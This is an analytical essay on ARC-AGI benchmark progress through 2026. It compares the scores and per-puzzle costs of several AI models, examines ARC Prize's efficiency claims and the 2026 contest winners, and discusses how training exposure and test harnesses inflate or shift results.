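After GPT-5.2 Pro beat o3-preview's top score on ARC-AGI-1, cheaper models soon did too, and by the summer of 2026 a similar score cost about two cents a puzzle. The table compares the two versions of o3 with four later models. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Deep Think come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, and the last row comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. o3-preview's cost is the estimate based on o3-pro's price.

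| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, high compute | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | – | – |
| Released o3, high effort | Mid-2025 | 60.8% | $0.50 | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 | 54.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 | 68.8% | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | February 2026 | 96% | $7.17 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
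| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, max effort | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

With only 100 puzzles, most of these ARC-AGI-1 scores are too close to rank, though the costs differ far more. GPT-5.2 Pro's three-point lead over o3-preview is smaller than the combined standard error of 4.4 points, and DeepSeek's lead is half as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's. Only Deep Think's 96 percent is clearly higher than o3-preview's 87.5 percent, by just over two standard errors.

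The DeepSeek model also gains little from extra reasoning on the old test, scoring 84 percent at low effort, 87 at high and 89 at max. On ARC-AGI-2 it scores 46, 56 and 61.4 percent at the same settings. Luck also plays a part, since ARC Prize's puzzle-by-puzzle results include several public puzzles that the model solved at high effort but failed at max. DeepSeek has made the model free to download. Thomas Dietterich said in December 2024 that outsiders would need an open equivalent of o3 before they could judge its result. They now have an open model that matches o3's score, though nobody can tell whether it works the same way.

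### What the 390-fold claim compares

ARC Prize has claimed a 390-fold gain in efficiency in one year. The gain would be 290-fold or 2,900-fold at the other two prices per token that ARC Prize has assumed for o3-preview. The claim has a bigger problem than the choice of price.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes the saving largely to less parallel sampling. At o3-pro's price, one o3-preview attempt of about 56,000 tokens cost $4.46. ARC Prize gives later models two attempts at each puzzle, so if GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 covers both, each cost $5.82, about 30 percent more than an o3-preview attempt. On these figures, the whole saving came from making two attempts instead of 1,024.

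That is still an improvement, because each attempt had become much more likely to succeed. But the size of the improvement depends on how many of its 1,024 attempts o3-preview needed, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. If the score had levelled off by the sixtieth attempt, OpenAI could have got the same result for about $270 a puzzle, and GPT-5.2 Pro would have been only 23 times cheaper.

o3-preview's low-compute setting is a better starting point, since it wasted far less. It cost $27 a puzzle for 75.7 percent. GPT-5.2 Pro cost less than half as much and scored 15 points higher, which is good progress for a year but a long way from 390-fold.

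The later fall in price is harder to dismiss. About 19 months after the December test, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 13 points higher than o3-preview's low-compute setting and cost less than a thousandth as much. The high-compute setting cost about 230,000 times as much as V4 Flash. The low-compute comparison is more informative, because that setting used six attempts, which is close to what a customer might reasonably pay for.

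### Ord's forecast

In his January 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord guessed that it would take "less than 6 years" for AI systems to exceed 88 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at human-level cost, or about $3 a puzzle. About 13 months later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93 percent at $1.88 a puzzle. The forecast was correct, but Ord had plainly expected a much longer wait, since he wrote that OpenAI was offering a glimpse of what the same money would buy in 2030.

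He had assumed costs would fall about fourfold a year, which would have meant a drop of about ninefold between the December test and the DeepSeek result. They fell more than a thousandfold, even measured from the low-compute setting.

Part of the error came from assuming that only steady progress would bring down the high-compute run's cost. Much of that cost came from repeated attempts at the same puzzles, which a model that usually solves a puzzle on the first try no longer needs. Ord had also warned that his rate came from the history of training and might be wrong for inference.

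The thousandfold figure may not apply to AI in general. Many companies were trying to beat this particular test, and the price of a small model built for cheap use may be a poor guide to the cost of harder work. Retail prices also depend on competition. Still, Ord was right in his main complaint in January 2025, that people mistook the jump from 32 to 88 percent for three months of progress. Such a score did not become affordable until about 14 months after the December test.

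*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* nevertheless puts even the most efficient leading models at 20 to 40 times the cost of "human cognitive effort". If Opus 4.6 is among them, this implies a human cost of 5 to 9 cents per puzzle, far less than anyone paid the human participants and closer to the few cents of energy that ARC Prize had mentioned in 2024. DeepSeek's price of two cents is below this implied human cost.

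### From 3 percent to 85 on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 was meant to stay difficult for AI models for longer than ARC-AGI-1. The released o3 solved about 3 percent of it at medium effort in April 2025. By November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31 percent, according to ARC Prize (2025).

A company called Poetiq then built a program around Gemini 3 Pro that raised the score to 54 percent, at $30.57 a puzzle. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) compares this with Google's own Deep Think mode, which at the time scored 45 percent at $77.16 a puzzle. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq's system runs the code the language model writes, checks the result, corrects errors and combines several independent runs. Greenblatt and Berman had done much the same with older models in 2024.

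The advantage of such a program ended in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's score. By February 2026 Opus 4.6 had reached 68.8 percent and Deep Think 84.6 percent, and Deep Think's price had fallen from $77.16 to $13.62 a puzzle. o3-preview seemed to gain so slowly from extra samples that reaching 85 percent would have taken about a trillion times the computing used at its low setting, but within a year better models made such an increase unnecessary.

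*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, which covers results up to February 2026, suggested that companies might only be hiding a lack of reasoning behind scale. That was reasonable at the time, since leading models spent $7 to $14 a puzzle to score about 85 percent, while the best contest entry, on limited hardware, scored only 24 percent. Results from later in 2026 count heavily against that suggestion. DeepSeek scored 61.4 percent, about the same as the average person, at four cents a puzzle, and the contest entries improved even more.

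### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize released the results of its last contest on ARC-AGI-2 on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 percent on the private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25 percent, and Tufa Labs came second. Chollet and colleagues give the previous year's winning score as 24 percent, at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle.

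EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. According to *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, ARC Prize kept its old target of 85 percent, but because this was the test's final year, it promised the prize to the top scorer even if no team reached the target. The four teams that scored above 85 percent shared a separate $150,000 bonus.

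These results address several complaints about o3-preview. The programs ran without internet access on puzzles their developers could not see, and the winning code is public. They were also cheap to run, since ARC Prize limits contest entries to $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each. Chen's score has a standard error of 2.6 points on 120 puzzles, so its 95 percent range is about 86 to 96 percent. The best score among many entries is usually partly due to luck, so the true figure may be in the lower part of that range. Luck is unlikely to explain why four teams all passed the threshold.

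Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents*, describes one of the leading systems, which scored 87.22 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. (The prizes depended on a different hidden set.) It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, and works in two stages:

1. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle independently, each in its own workspace. Each copy writes programs that turn input grids into output grids, and tests them.
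2. Another step, the refiner, inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers.

The system can test its programs only against the example pairs, because those are the only grids for which it has the correct outputs. Pfister and Jud criticised this feature of ARC in early 2025. They had little evidence that o3-preview relied on it, but Frieder's system does so by design, and Poetiq's program also checks its code before answering.

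Even so, most of the programs the method tried must have been sensible guesses rather than the product of blind search. A contest run covers 240 hidden puzzles, according to Case and Danger in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Frieder's system had twelve hours on four modest graphics chips, an average of three minutes a puzzle, and a large language model cannot write very many programs in that time.

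Much of the engineering went into making the model fit. Its 176 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, and would take up about 66 gigabytes at three bits each. Frieder removed some of the model's "experts", which are blocks of parameters that it uses only for certain tokens, and stored the remaining experts at three bits per parameter. Further training repaired some of the damage this caused. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices together. But a contest team in 2024 had no open model this capable to compress, which probably explains much of the rise in scores since then.

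### Practice with the format

A model that scores well on hidden puzzles may still have seen similar material in training. In its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize reported that Gemini 3's reasoning used the test's colour code, such as green for 3, although the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC or colours. The code is an arbitrary convention of the test, so Gemini must have learned it from ARC material during training.

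Chollet and colleagues call the wider problem knowledge-dependent overfitting. A hidden test set guards against ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises the answers to particular puzzles. It does not help if the training data contain many puzzles of the same kind, because the model can then become good at ARC-like puzzles without becoming equally good at unfamiliar kinds of problem.

Gemini's use of the colour names proves only that it was exposed to ARC material, and much of the public material states the colour code. It does not show how many points that exposure added. Beger and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's score fell by about 14 points when they gave it symbols instead of digits. That drop is a rough guide to the effect, and may be too high. A loss of that size would lower a score of 90 percent to the mid-seventies, which would matter but would leave most of the improvement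 since GPT-4o.

The winners of the 2025 contest relied on practice much more openly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that they needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2. A person needs only a handful of examples. By Chollet's 2019 definition, needing that much practice makes a system less intelligent.

### Very small networks

Networks thousands of times smaller than a language model are further evidence against treating an ARC score as a measure of reasoning. They were not trained on any text and can only do these puzzles.

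The best known is Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has about seven million parameters. It stores a current answer and a separate set of working notes, both as numbers, and repeatedly passes them through the same small network to improve the answer. ARC Prize reports that the model scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters, and has no training before the test. It starts afresh on each puzzle and searches for the shortest description of the grids, on the theory that the shortest description covering all the examples will capture the rule. It solves 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and about 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

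In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained another small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It learned from the public training puzzles and from the examples in the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The whole run on the 400 Public Evaluation puzzles cost 67 cents, about a sixth of a cent each. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. If so, ARC-AGI-1 mostly tests the ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways, and practice helps more than the test's designers intended.

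Some of these networks did about as well as the released o3 at low effort, which scored 41 percent, and better than o1, whose best score was 35 percent. The comparison slightly favors the networks, because Vakde's result is for the easier public set. A score in the forties on ARC-AGI-1 by any system is therefore weak evidence of general reasoning. None of the three networks came close to o3-preview's 75.7 percent.

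It would also be wrong to dismiss these systems as cheats. CompressARC starts with almost no knowledge or experience, so by the same definition it may count as more intelligent than a language model trained on most of the internet. Anyone who finds that absurd disagrees with the definition, because an ARC score alone cannot distinguish a narrow system that learns efficiently from a broad one already well prepared by its training.

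Comparing scores across the two tests is somewhat more informative. The small networks lose more than four fifths of their score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, as did the released o3, which fell from 60.8 to 6.5 percent. Opus 4.6 loses only about a quarter and Deep Think an eighth. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes a two- to threefold drop as common to every kind of system and treats it as a sign of a fundamental limitation, but its own figures for Opus 4.6 and Deep Think show much smaller drops. Later models of the same general type as o3 had largely overcome whatever held it back on the harder puzzles.

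Small and simple systems have also been improving on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger wrote a program with no neural network that combines hand-written pattern detectors with an evolutionary search for short programs. It solves 13.33 percent of the test's public puzzles, for a few thousandths of a cent each. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard. That is slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro had scored a year earlier, so a middling score on the newer test, too, now means less than it did.

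### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static grids with small games that come without instructions, and scores on it depend heavily on the software around the model. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in ARC Prize's standard setup and 100 percent in another. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports the perfect score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier version of the model, explains the difference. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward from move to move. The alternative preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with GPT-5.6.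 The standard setup treats all companies' models alike, but it also makes a model discard thoughts that a human player would remember, so neither number is obviously the true one. The problem, as with o3 and o1 in December 2024, is that people compare scores from different conditions. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports set the earlier Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6, although only Astra had been allowed to keep its reasoning.
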